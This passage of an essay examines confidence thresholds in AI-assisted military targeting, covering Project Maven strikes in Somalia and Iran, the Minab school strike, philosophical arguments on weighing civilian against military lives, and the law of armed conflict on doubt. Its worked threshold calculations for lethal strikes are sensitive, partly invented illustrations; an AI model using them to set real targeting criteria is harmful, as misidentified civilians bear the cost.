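| Rating | People with that rating | Share who are operatives | Days on which officers use them | People wrongly targeted per day |
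|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 500 | 92% | 1 to 5 | 8 |
| 80 to 89 | 700 | 75% | 6 to 12 | 25 |
| 70 to 79 | 1,000 | 50% | 13 to 22 | 50 |

By the sixth day, the officers have used up everyone rated 90 or more and must either miss the quota or accept lower ratings. If they keep meeting it, the number of people wrongly targeted per day rises from 8 to 50 in two weeks. The highest-rated group has 11.5 operatives for each wrongly targeted person, and the lowest-rated group has one. The commander may have strong, unchanged views about how much a civilian life is worth, but meeting the quota still requires lowering the threshold as the list runs out.

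B.'s testimony fits this pattern. He said that the officers got through their targets very quickly and that people shouted at them to bring more. His account doesn't establish that the army had a numerical quota. But where there is pressure for more targets, those who apply it share responsibility for the threshold, even if a junior officer or a data specialist changes the setting.

### Project Maven and the strikes in Somalia

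Project Maven, an American programme, began as a set of computer vision programs for drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its role, and the software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen. Public reporting covers the system's speed and accuracy far more than its thresholds.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. "Detection accuracy" could mean that the software missed more than 70% of the vehicles, which would mostly endanger American troops and their allies, or that more than 70% of its marks were wrong, which would put civilians at more risk.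 Whoever chose the threshold could have reduced one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so it is hard to judge from a single accuracy figure what the software did in the field.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, reports that Maven contributed to a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

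According to Barakat's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the commander judged that it was a target. A higher threshold might have hidden the vehicle, but it might equally have hidden a truck full of gunmen. If the account is correct, it is evidence that the commander misjudged what a correct detection meant.

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts, and she writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower. Those were presumably risks to the American programme, since a misidentified Somali was in as much danger as a misidentified Iraqi. If the lower risks made officials more willing to try out unreliable software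 in Somalia, they gave less weight to errors there without having to change any number in the software.

Airwars compared the US strikes that it had documented in Somalia in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
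| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher average per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with only 64 strikes in the earlier period, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

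A before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effects from those of other changes at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that in 2017 the Pentagon moved approval authority away from the White House, allowed lower-ranking commanders to authorise strikes and reduced the standard of certainty about civilian casualties.

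Such a change in policy can increase errors even if the software stays the same. Suppose a program marks 100 vehicles and, under the near-certainty rule, officers approve strikes on the 5 with the strongest evidence. Under a looser rule, they might approve 15, and the 10 additional strikes would rest on weaker evidence. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a strike in Somalia under the loosened rules in which an American task force mistook a woman and a child for an adult man.

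To isolate Maven's effect, an analyst would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, though it sometimes answers questions about single cases. After a strike on 2 February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a military spokesperson told Airwars that an investigation had found no indication that AI played any part in the targeting, but outsiders had no independent way to check this.

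*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, acknowledges these limits. Its subheading says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support that narrower claim, which is a fair reply to officials who promised more precise strikes, but they don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Maven may have contributed by finding more targets, as its designers intended, which could have raised the death toll even if its accuracy had been excellent.

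### Maven in the Iran war

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record", which is meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported nearly all of them. This doesn't show how many strikes depended on a classifier's score, because "supported" could mean that Maven found the target or only that staff used it to organise a strike on a target they already knew about.

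In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares the system to a Google Earth for war, in which dots on a map show details such as what is at a location and whether it is friendly or hostile. If commanders see a dot labelled hostile without a score or the date of the evidence, they can't apply their own standard of certainty and must rely on whoever set the criteria for that label.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that staff used to spend hours compiling lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir employs several former senior officers, and some of them work at the headquarters of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, to keep the software running. The people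 who build the system and the people who use it may therefore work in the same building, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell which of them chose a setting.

### The Minab school

The Minab school strike described earlier, in which at least 123 children died, had a different kind of cause. The Los Angeles Times, which interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation, reports that a military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

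No confidence threshold would have caught this error. The database listed the site as military, with no warning that the entry might be out of date, and raising a classifier's threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 would not have changed that entry. A limit on the age of the evidence might have caught it, such as a rule that nobody may attack a site unless an analyst has checked its use within the past year. But a strict limit would also prevent attacks on real military sites that nobody had time to recheck.

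Officials disagree about how much AI contributed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites officials who told The New York Times in March that human error, not new technology, was the likely cause. The officials who later spoke to the Los Angeles Times also blamed old intelligence, but said some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials' two explanations are compatible. The record was wrong because people hadn't updated it, and misplaced trust in the software could have made them less likely to notice.

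Senior officials had also made decisions that reduced the chance of catching the mistake. The administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. Officials couldn't say whether a review would have revealed the school. Even so, cutting reviewers and time lowers the certainty behind each strike, much as lowering a threshold does, and senior officials made these cuts, not engineers or field commanders.

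More recent images would not have been enough if software had misread them. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals published simulations in which it gave AI models from eight companies satellite images of the Minab site from as recently as 2025. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that many of the models regularly identified the school as a military objective. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often. Anthropic replied that the test measured image recognition, not performance in any real operation. The test used commercial models and did not involve Maven, so it does not show what went wrong in February. Still, if the images had been up to date, a classifier's threshold could have mattered at Minab.

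After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. They need a threshold too. Someone must decide how strong a sign of trouble has to be before the software warns a planner, and the published account doesn't identify who does. The software could miss another school if the threshold is too high, while a threshold that is too low would produce so many warnings that planners start to ignore them.

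## How a misidentified civilian weighs against a missed threat

Setting a threshold of 0.90 on calibrated scores means treating one misidentified civilian as equal to nine missed threats. Moral philosophers disagree about whether nine is too high or too low, and some deny that any number could be right. Some count every life equally and favor whatever leads to the fewest deaths. Others hold that killing a civilian is worse than failing to prevent a death, that a state owes more to its own soldiers than to foreign civilians, or that everyone has a right not to be attacked on weak evidence, however many other people the attack might save.

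### Counting every life equally

The argument for minimising expected deaths is simple. A soldier loses as much by dying as a civilian does, so a force that accepts two soldiers' deaths to avoid one civilian's lets an extra person die for no good reason. Bohrer and Osiel, in a law review article on how much risk soldiers should bear, give the legal philosopher David Luban as the representative of the view that soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal value. (Someone can hold that view without wanting to minimise the total number of deaths, since people of equal value may also have equal rights.)

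Even if all lives count equally, the cost ratio depends on how many people a missed threat would go on to kill. Suppose a mistaken strike kills one civilian, and a fighter left alone kills 0.2 people on average. One mistaken strike is then as bad as five missed fighters, so the ratio is 5 and the threshold is 0.83. For a rocket launcher that is about to kill ten people, the ratio is 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.09. The force should then destroy a vehicle even if it is almost ten times as likely to be a farmer's lorry as a launcher.

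In *Killing in the Fog of War*, the legal scholar Adil Haque (2012) criticizes what he calls the "Balancing Approach", in which the certainty soldiers need varies with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. His main objection is that it would permit soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. Military lawyers still defend similar views. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) treat certainty as one part of an overall assessment of the situation rather than as a fixed threshold, although they warn against applying their formulas mechanically.

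A strictly equal count also has to include the fighter's own life. A strike then kills one person whether or not it is a mistake, so it saves lives on balance only if the target would otherwise kill more than one. A force could never attack a fighter expected to kill 0.2 people, even if it were certain who he was. Almost nobody fights wars on that basis, but anyone who leaves the fighter's death out of the count has decided that the fighter has lost some of his claim to life, which is a judgment about rights.

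### Killing and letting die

A soldier who shoots a farmer by mistake kills a civilian, while one who holds fire on a man who was in fact a fighter lets the fighter's victims die. Many philosophers think killing is worse than letting die, and Haque builds this difference into his account of how certain a soldier must be. He argues that soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone they believe to be a civilian or do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above the minimum certainty this rule sets, the required level depends on how much harm each error would do, with extra weight given to mistakenly killing a civilian.

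Both the extra weight on killing and the minimum confidence level are necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that killing is three times as bad as letting die. For the launcher that is about to kill ten people, the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.3, but the threshold is only 0.23. The extra weight alone would therefore permit an attack on a vehicle that is probably a lorry. The minimum rules this out if a reasonable belief must at least be more likely true than false.

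The civilian's innocence alone can't explain the extra weight. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) calls people innocent if they have kept the full protection of their right to life. They can lose that protection, for example, by being responsible for an unjustified threat that somebody can avert only by killing them. A misidentified farmer is innocent in this sense, but the soldiers or villagers whom a missed fighter would kill may be innocent too. The extra weight has to come from a difference in what the attacker does to the farmer and to them.

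Lazar also argues that killing an innocent person is worse when the risk of doing so was higher at the time of the act. In his example, a demolition worker blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version, she had good reason to think the building was empty and put the risk of killing someone at 1%. In the other, she had heard a voice and put the risk at 80%. Lazar thinks she wrongs the man more seriously in the second version, because she shows him more disrespect and leaves his survival more to luck. By accepting an 80% risk, she treats avoiding his death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the job, compared with at most 100 times the profit if she accepts a 1% risk.

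This is the same reasoning used to infer, from a confidence threshold, the relative weight given to a misidentified civilian and a missed threat. Both inferences face the same objection, that a person's choice may imply values the person doesn't hold. Lazar replies that the worker can show disrespect without feeling ill will, because indifference to the man's standing is enough.

Lazar extends the argument to mistakes about who someone is. A man on a roof seems to be aiming a rifle at a crowd, but he is holding a camera with a long lens. Killing him is worse if the killer thought there was an 80% chance he was innocent than if she thought there was a 1% chance. He adds that the wrong grows faster and faster as innocence becomes more likely.

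If he is right, the simple cost rule has to change, because it assumes that every mistaken killing is equally bad. Suppose instead that the badness grows with the square of the probability of innocence, and that a mistaken killing at a 10% chance of innocence is as bad as nine missed threats. The threshold is then 0.90, as before. If missed threats become nine times as bad, the simple rule lowers the threshold to 0.50. The revised rule lowers it only to 0.80, because a mistaken killing at a 20% chance of innocence is four times as bad as one at 10%. The square is invented for illustration, but any similar curve makes the threshold less sensitive to military pressure. Such a curve also implies that officers who lower a threshold to find more targets, as Lavender's users reportedly did, make more mistakes and worse ones.

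The argument applies more strongly to some civilians than to others. Lazar (2015) uses it to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, because to an attacker, an innocent civilian almost always seems more likely to be innocent than an innocent soldier does. It gives little protection to a farmer whom a classifier scores at 0.97, since the attacker was nearly sure that he was a fighter. Lazar also measures risk by what the attacker sincerely believes. If a commander trusts a displayed score of 0.90 when only 60% of such people are fighters, a mistaken killing counts as the result of a 10% risk, even though the actual risk was 40%. The commander may still be at fault for not checking, and so may a developer who never tested the scores.

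*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) argues against Haque that the minimum should be the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, because a standard that depends on soldiers' beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. It also argues that giving killing extra weight above the minimum counts the same consideration twice. It adds that even if the extra weight were legitimate, it would be small, because soldiers have special duties to one another. A soldier who fails to stop an attack on his own unit has failed people he promised to protect, which is worse than failing to rescue a stranger.

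### What a state owes its own soldiers

In 2009, the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence, debated Israel's operation in Gaza with the political philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer in The New York Review of Books. Kasher and Yadlin denied holding that the safety of "our" soldiers simply comes before that of "their" civilians. They wrote that a state is responsible for everyone in territory it effectively controls. Elsewhere, they argued, its army must try to spare civilians, for instance with leaflets and telephone warnings, but the state has no justification for endangering its soldiers to do so.

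Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, defend this on the grounds that a soldier is also a citizen, and that a democratic state's highest duty is to protect its citizens' lives. Israel's ordinary soldiers are conscripts, and Kasher and Yadlin think a conscript who asks why the state is risking his life deserves a compelling answer. They don't think the safety of a terrorist's neighbours is one. They place the main responsibility for harm to those neighbours on the people who fight from among them. They also ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a neighbour who chose not to leave.

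Kasher and Yadlin were writing about civilians near a real target, not civilians mistaken for one, so not all of their arguments apply to misidentification. The argument from a state's duty to its conscripts does apply. If harming a misidentified civilian is counted as 9 times as bad as missing a threat, a state that counts its own soldiers' lives double reduces that ratio to 4.5 for threats to those soldiers, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.82. But the argument about the neighbour who stayed is weak when software mistakes a farmer in his own field for a fighter and no real fighter is nearby.

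Margalit and Walzer reply that warnings are not enough. In Vietnam, American forces warned people to leave "free fire zones", but some always stayed because they were old or sick, were caring for someone who was, feared looters or had nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out who is still there, which will probably put its soldiers in danger. Margalit and Walzer accept that a state may take risks to rescue its own citizens that it would not take for foreigners, but they consider citizenship irrelevant when the state's soldiers impose risks on civilians. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* discusses the resulting rule that a commander should treat civilians at risk as if they were citizens of the commander's own state.

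Walzer's *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin* (2016) argues that his opponents are already committed to accepting some risk. They uphold the rule that an attack must not cause disproportionate harm to civilians, and in many battles following that rule means giving up the safest method of attack. Walzer admits that "some risk" is imprecise guidance, but says philosophers in their offices cannot offer anything more exact.

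Haque is more definite, arguing that soldiers must either take whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty or hold their fire. They must also take further precautions, unless a precaution would add substantially more risk to them than it removes from civilians. For example, a soldier must move closer if doing so lowers a civilian's risk of death by 20 percentage points and raises his own by 2, but he need not if those figures are reversed.

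The philosopher Jeff McMahan sets another limit, arguing that priority for soldiers can be plausible only if they are fighting a just war, because soldiers can't be entitled to kill more civilians in order to pursue unjust aims more safely. Almost every government believes its own war is just, so in practice this limit will rarely stop one from giving its soldiers extra weight, but McMahan's argument implies that some of them are wrong to do so.

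Walzer has the stronger argument about misidentification. The soldiers' claim to protection is a good reason for the state not to waste their lives, but a much weaker reason to shift the danger to someone who threatens nobody. However, his reply doesn't set a ratio, so a commander who accepts it could still choose 3 or 30.

### A limit on the risk to each person

The positions so far, apart from Haque's minimum, would let a large enough benefit outweigh any mistake. Someone who believes in a right against attack may refuse to add up benefits this way. On the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji's reading, Haque presents the legal rule of civilian immunity as based on a right that trumps utility, no matter how many people an attack would save. Benbaji himself tentatively suggests that civilian immunity is a moral right that depends on convention. The appeal of a right is clearest from the victim's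 side, since a man who might be a farmer can object that saving ten strangers doesn't improve the evidence against him.

Such a right could forbid attacks on anyone less than, say, 95% likely to be a fighter, or it could cap each civilian's chance of being attacked by mistake. A defender of this position should probably want both limits, because neither is enough alone. As the earlier worked examples showed, when nearly everyone is a fighter, a weak classifier can meet the first limit and still flag most of the civilians. When fighters are rare, two in five of the people flagged can be civilians even under a 1% cap.

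It is difficult to decide where to set limits on the risk to civilians. A limit of zero would rule out war altogether. McMahan, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, describes the underlying problem as explaining how fighting can be permissible when it inevitably kills people who have done nothing to lose their rights. Setting a limit above zero means deciding how much risk innocent people must bear, and that decision presumably takes into account what a force gains by fighting. Choosing the limit would then involve the same trade-off, although it would no longer vary from strike to strike.

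Lazar's *In dubious battle* (2018) considers a fixed standard for killing, equivalent to the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt", and concludes that it faces insurmountable obstacles. Lazar prefers to fit moral constraints into decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. A fixed limit of 95% forbids killing a man who is 94.9% likely to be a fighter, even to save ten people, but no longer protects him at 95.1%. A decision rule could instead give very great weight to the wrong of killing an innocent person, and let that weight rise smoothly with the chance that he is innocent. This would still protect the man in most situations, but a large enough threat to others could outweigh his claim to protection.

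### Three cases

The positions are easier to compare with numbers. In each case below, a mistaken strike kills one civilian, a missed fighter may kill two soldiers, and the fighter's own death does not count.

- A patrol sees a man who is 70% likely to be a fighter. If he is, he will kill two soldiers within seconds unless they shoot first.
- A man who is 80% likely to be a fighter is about to disappear into a town. If he is one, there is a 90% chance of finding him again before he does any harm. Otherwise he will kill two soldiers, so letting him go costs 0.2 expected deaths.
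- Analysts are watching a man who is 90% likely to be a fighter, and almost nothing depends on striking now. If he is one, there is a 1% chance that he will kill two soldiers in the coming week, so waiting costs 0.02 expected deaths.

The table gives the threshold that each position implies, with invented weights.

| | About to kill (70%) | Can be found again (80%) | No hurry (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
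| Every life equal | 0.33: strike | 0.83: wait | 0.98: wait |
| Killing three times as bad as letting die | 0.60: strike | 0.94: wait | 0.99: wait |
| Own soldiers' lives count double | 0.20: strike | 0.71: strike | 0.96: wait |
| Fixed minimum of 95% | 0.95: wait | 0.95: wait | 0.95: wait |

In the emergency, only the fixed minimum requires the patrol to hold its fire, and most people would probably think that is too much to require of the soldiers. But if the man were only 40% likely to be a fighter, counting lives equally would still require them to shoot someone who is probably a civilian. Haque would forbid this. He would also want to know whether the soldiers could take cover and look again, because that would change the case.

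When the man can be found again, whether to strike at once depends on how much weight soldiers' lives are given relative to civilians' lives and how dangerous a second search would be. If soldiers would probably die in that search, striking at once could be the better choice even if their lives and civilians' lives count equally.

When there is no hurry, all four positions forbid striking a man who is 90% likely to be a fighter. Haque reaches the same result by a different route. He holds that, except in rare cases, soldiers may carry out a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat only if they have conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. Evidence that leaves a one in ten chance of killing an innocent man is not conclusive. At 97%, the positions disagree again, because the fixed minimum permits the strike while an equal count still forbids it. A fixed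 minimum is therefore the most cautious rule in an emergency and the least cautious when there is time, unless its defenders add a rule against unnecessary strikes.

The expected harm from waiting stays low only if the analysts learn something in the meantime. A 1% weekly risk of an attack adds up to about a 41% chance over a year, or 0.8 expected deaths. An army accused of killing people in the third situation will usually answer that it was in the second, because a militant who is at home tonight may fight tomorrow. Choosing a moral theory doesn't settle that disagreement, because it is about facts, such as how often such people go on to kill.

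### One strike or thousands

A soldier deciding whether to attack one man can hope the identification is correct, but whoever sets a threshold for thousands of strikes knows roughly how many people the strikes will kill by mistake, though not who they will be. If a force attacks 2,000 people who are each 95% likely to be fighters, it should expect to kill about 100 who are not. If the errors are independent, the number will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130.

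One argument is that adopting a 95% threshold as a policy is morally no different from deciding each strike separately at 95% certainty. Two thousand soldiers who each decided separately would kill the same number of innocent people as the policy. If each of their decisions is justified, and harms simply add up, then the policy is justified too. The ratio of fighters to civilians is also the same, since 1,900 to 100 is 19 to 1, the same as the odds for a single strike.

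Lazar's work supports part of this argument. He imagines a worker demolishing a building when there is an 80% chance that one of ten people, each equally likely, is inside. The worker thinks there is only an 8% chance that she will kill the man who in fact dies. Lazar calls the question tricky, but judges that she wrongs him just as much as if he were the only person who could have been there. By the same reasoning, not knowing which civilians will die doesn't make a policy any less wrong.

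But under his principle, a killing is worse the more likely the action was to kill an innocent person. A single strike at 95% certainty has a 5% chance of doing so, while a policy of 60 such strikes has about a 95% chance. This creates a problem, because the same death counts as worse if the action is taken to be the policy rather than the strike. If disrespect depends on how the attacker values civilians against military gains, the strike and the policy are equally disrespectful, because the gains grow along with the risk.

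The policy does limit how the people responsible can explain the deaths afterwards. *Mistakes in War* (2024) cites three American attacks that the military called mistakes or accidents. One was a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. Nobody intended to kill civilians in these attacks. The 100 deaths under the policy would also be unintended, but a ministry that had measured the error rate beforehand could not call the total unexpected.

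A ministry that foresees wrongful deaths has more opportunity to prevent them than a soldier does. The traditional doctrine of double effect excuses foreseen harm to bystanders if the attacker doesn't intend it and it isn't disproportionate. Walzer's revision adds that attackers must take positive measures to reduce the harm, even at some risk to themselves. The same requirement makes sense for misidentified civilians. A soldier under fire may have a second to decide, but a ministry that foresees 100 wrongful deaths has months to improve the data, hire reviewers or raise the threshold.

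Rules of engagement and training have always affected how many civilians soldiers shoot by mistake, and a general could in principle have estimated the number. Software makes the estimate easier and puts much of the choice into one setting, the confidence threshold. It can also concentrate the mistakes on one group, because copies of the same classifier repeat the same errors, whereas soldiers' errors tend to vary. If a classifier mistakes bakery vans for launchers, most of the people wrongly killed may be bakery workers. A death toll that seemed acceptable when everyone shared the risk is harder to defend to a small group that bears nearly all of it.

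None of this makes software worse than soldiers overall. If soldiers working without the system would have mistakenly killed 200 civilians and the system kills 100, refusing to use it would mean 100 more deaths. The bakers could still complain about its use, because some of them would have been safe without it, but the 200 could also complain if it were not used.

### The comparison with Blackstone's ratio

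Criminal lawyers have argued for centuries about rules that will predictably punish some innocent people. Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer was part of a plea for caution with circumstantial evidence. He added that no court should convict anyone of murder or manslaughter before the body was found. In 1970, US Supreme Court Justice John Harlan based the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt on the judgment that convicting the innocent is "far worse" than freeing the guilty. Cullerne Bown cites the legal scholar Daniel Epps as saying that lawyers do not take the ratio literally but use it to justify rules that reduce wrongful convictions, even when those rules cause more errors in total.

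Haque gives killing extra weight in much the same way. In both settings, a state acts against someone who may be innocent, and it treats harming an innocent person as a worse error than letting a dangerous one go. But the number ten doesn't carry over, and some of the reasons favor a higher number while others favor a lower one.

A wrongly acquitted defendant may commit another crime, but he is seldom an immediate threat. A fighter with a loaded launcher may kill ten people in the next minute, so a ratio suited to a courtroom could be far too high. When there is no hurry, it may be too low, because a strike can't be undone, whereas a court can release a wrongly convicted prisoner. The defendant also has a lawyer and a chance to answer the evidence, while the man on an analyst's screen usually doesn't know that anyone suspects him.

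Courts also decide what someone did in the past, which doesn't change during the trial, while attackers must decide whether someone is a lawful target now. A fighter who could lawfully be attacked in the morning may have surrendered by the afternoon. A trial must end in a verdict, but an attacker can often keep watching or try to capture the suspect. When one of those options has few drawbacks, the attacker doesn't have to choose between killing a possible civilian and letting a possible fighter go.

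## How certain the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to be

The law of armed conflict protects people and objects when there is doubt about whether they are civilian. It doesn't define how much doubt rules out an attack, and governments have given different answers. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states.

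### The rules on doubt and verification

Three provisions of the Protocol matter most for a confidence threshold:

- Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must consider that person a civilian.
- Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it is not.
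- Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, meaning a lawful target, and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids attacking it.

Read literally, Article 52(3) covers doubt about how the enemy is using a house, but not doubt about whether a shape on a screen is a launcher or a lorry. Schmitt and Schauss consider it self-evident that doubt can rule out attacks on other objects too. The duty to verify applies to the shape on the screen whether or not Article 52(3) does.

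The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so its rules bind them only if those rules are also customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Sari treats the duty to verify as customary. It is less clear whether the doubt rules are customary. The Pentagon denied that they were in its 2016 law of war manual, which Schmitt and Schauss think was a mistake. A group of experts on cyber operations agreed that the presumption for people is customary but could not agree about the one for objects. In its 2016 targeting doctrine, NATO recognised a presumption for objects but not for people.

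The Pentagon revised its manual in July 2023, bringing it closer to the treaty. The manual now requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It still doesn't set a percentage for how certain they must be. It also rules out attacking someone merely because he is a man of military age, so software that can only identify someone as an adult man can't by itself supply enough evidence for an attack.

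According to Sari, verifying a target requires an attacker to gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one the information concerns. The duty applies to that particular object. A staff may correctly decide that rocket launchers are lawful targets without having confirmed that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher.

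The rule requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that their targets are military. Governments rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" this, because they thought it unrealistic. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the danger to troops from taking a closer look and the competing demands on surveillance drones. An attacker who makes every practicable check and still hits a farmer's lorry has not necessarily broken the rule, but one who skips an easy check may have broken it even if the vehicle turns out to be a launcher.

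### How national standards differ

Sari compares the levels of certainty in several military manuals and in the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Seek more information even if there is "only slight doubt" |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
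| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" |

These standards concern different things, so they can't be neatly ranked from strict to lenient. The ICRC commentary describes when to look for more evidence, the British standard covers when to treat someone as a civilian, and the American standard depends partly on what the attacker believes. Only Norway's standard converts directly into a number, a probability above 50%. A force that attacked 100 people who were each 51% likely to be lawful targets would expect to hit 49 who were not. Norway's standard is therefore a very permissive minimum, although the force would also have to do everything feasible to verify each target.

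Many lawyers reject the "slight doubt" standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is seldom complete. The ICRC itself has since taken a more flexible position. Schmitt and Schauss quote its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, which asks attackers to be as certain as they reasonably can be in the circumstances. The relevant factors it lists include the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.

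The British standard also depends on the circumstances. Under the United Kingdom's manual, the doubt rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation, and France made a similar reservation when it joined the Protocol. A 20% chance that a man is a civilian might therefore count as substantial doubt when a patrol can wait, but not when the man seems about to shoot.

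A good-faith standard requires more than sincerity. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull writes that attackers must make reasonable assessments from the information they have or reasonably should have. An officer who sincerely trusts a software's overconfident score could fail that standard by never asking how the software performed in tests.

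Armed forces often set stricter standards by policy. American rules of engagement have defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate. Schmitt and Schauss argue that this definition reflects what commanders have ordered, not what the law requires. The "near certainty" standard that the United States adopted in 2013 for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields was also a policy. When an administration relaxes such a rule, as one did for Somalia in 2017, it may accept many more mistakes without changing its view of the law.

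### Whether the required certainty varies with the target

Schmitt and Schauss argue that there is no fixed level of certainty to find. In their view, the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept, and the worse a mistake would be, the less. They express this as an inequality, under which an attack is lawful when

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > harm from a mistake × probability of causing it.

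They then break each probability into factors. The probability of achieving the effect is the chance that the identification is correct, times the chance that the weapon destroys the target, times the degree to which destroying the target would produce the effect. The probability of causing harm by mistake is the chance that the identification is wrong, times the chance that the weapon destroys whatever it hits.

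If the weapon is equally likely to destroy its target either way, that factor cancels out. What remains is the expected-cost rule described earlier, with a cost ratio of

k = harm from a mistake / (value of the effect × degree to which the strike would produce it).

The required probability is again k / (k + 1). Suppose the harm from killing a misidentified civilian is 9 units. The table applies the rule to three targets, with invented values.

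| Suspected target | Value of the effect | Degree to which the strike would produce it | Ratio k | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fighter | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Commander whom the enemy could quickly replace | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Commander whom the enemy could not easily replace | 30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The first two results seem reasonable, but the third would let a force attack someone who is twice as likely to be a civilian as a commander. Schmitt and Schauss don't draw that conclusion. They call their ideas tentative and leave commanders to judge when they are certain enough. They also accept that nobody may attack on speculation, but a 33% chance supported by good intelligence isn't speculation, so that limit wouldn't rule out the attack.

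Their main legal argument is an analogy with proportionality. Since that rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage, they think the law should do the same when a target's identity is uncertain. The analogy is weak at an important point, because proportionality protects bystanders and, as Sari notes, applies only to attacks directed at military objectives. No military advantage makes it lawful to aim at a known civilian. If advantage can make up for weak evidence that someone is a lawful target, a man loses protection because he might be someone important.

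The wording of the treaty also supports a firm minimum. Articles 50(1) and 52(3) make no exception for valuable targets. During the negotiations, some delegates feared for their soldiers' safety, so they wanted the presumption about objects not to apply where opposing forces were in contact, but the final text contains no such exception.

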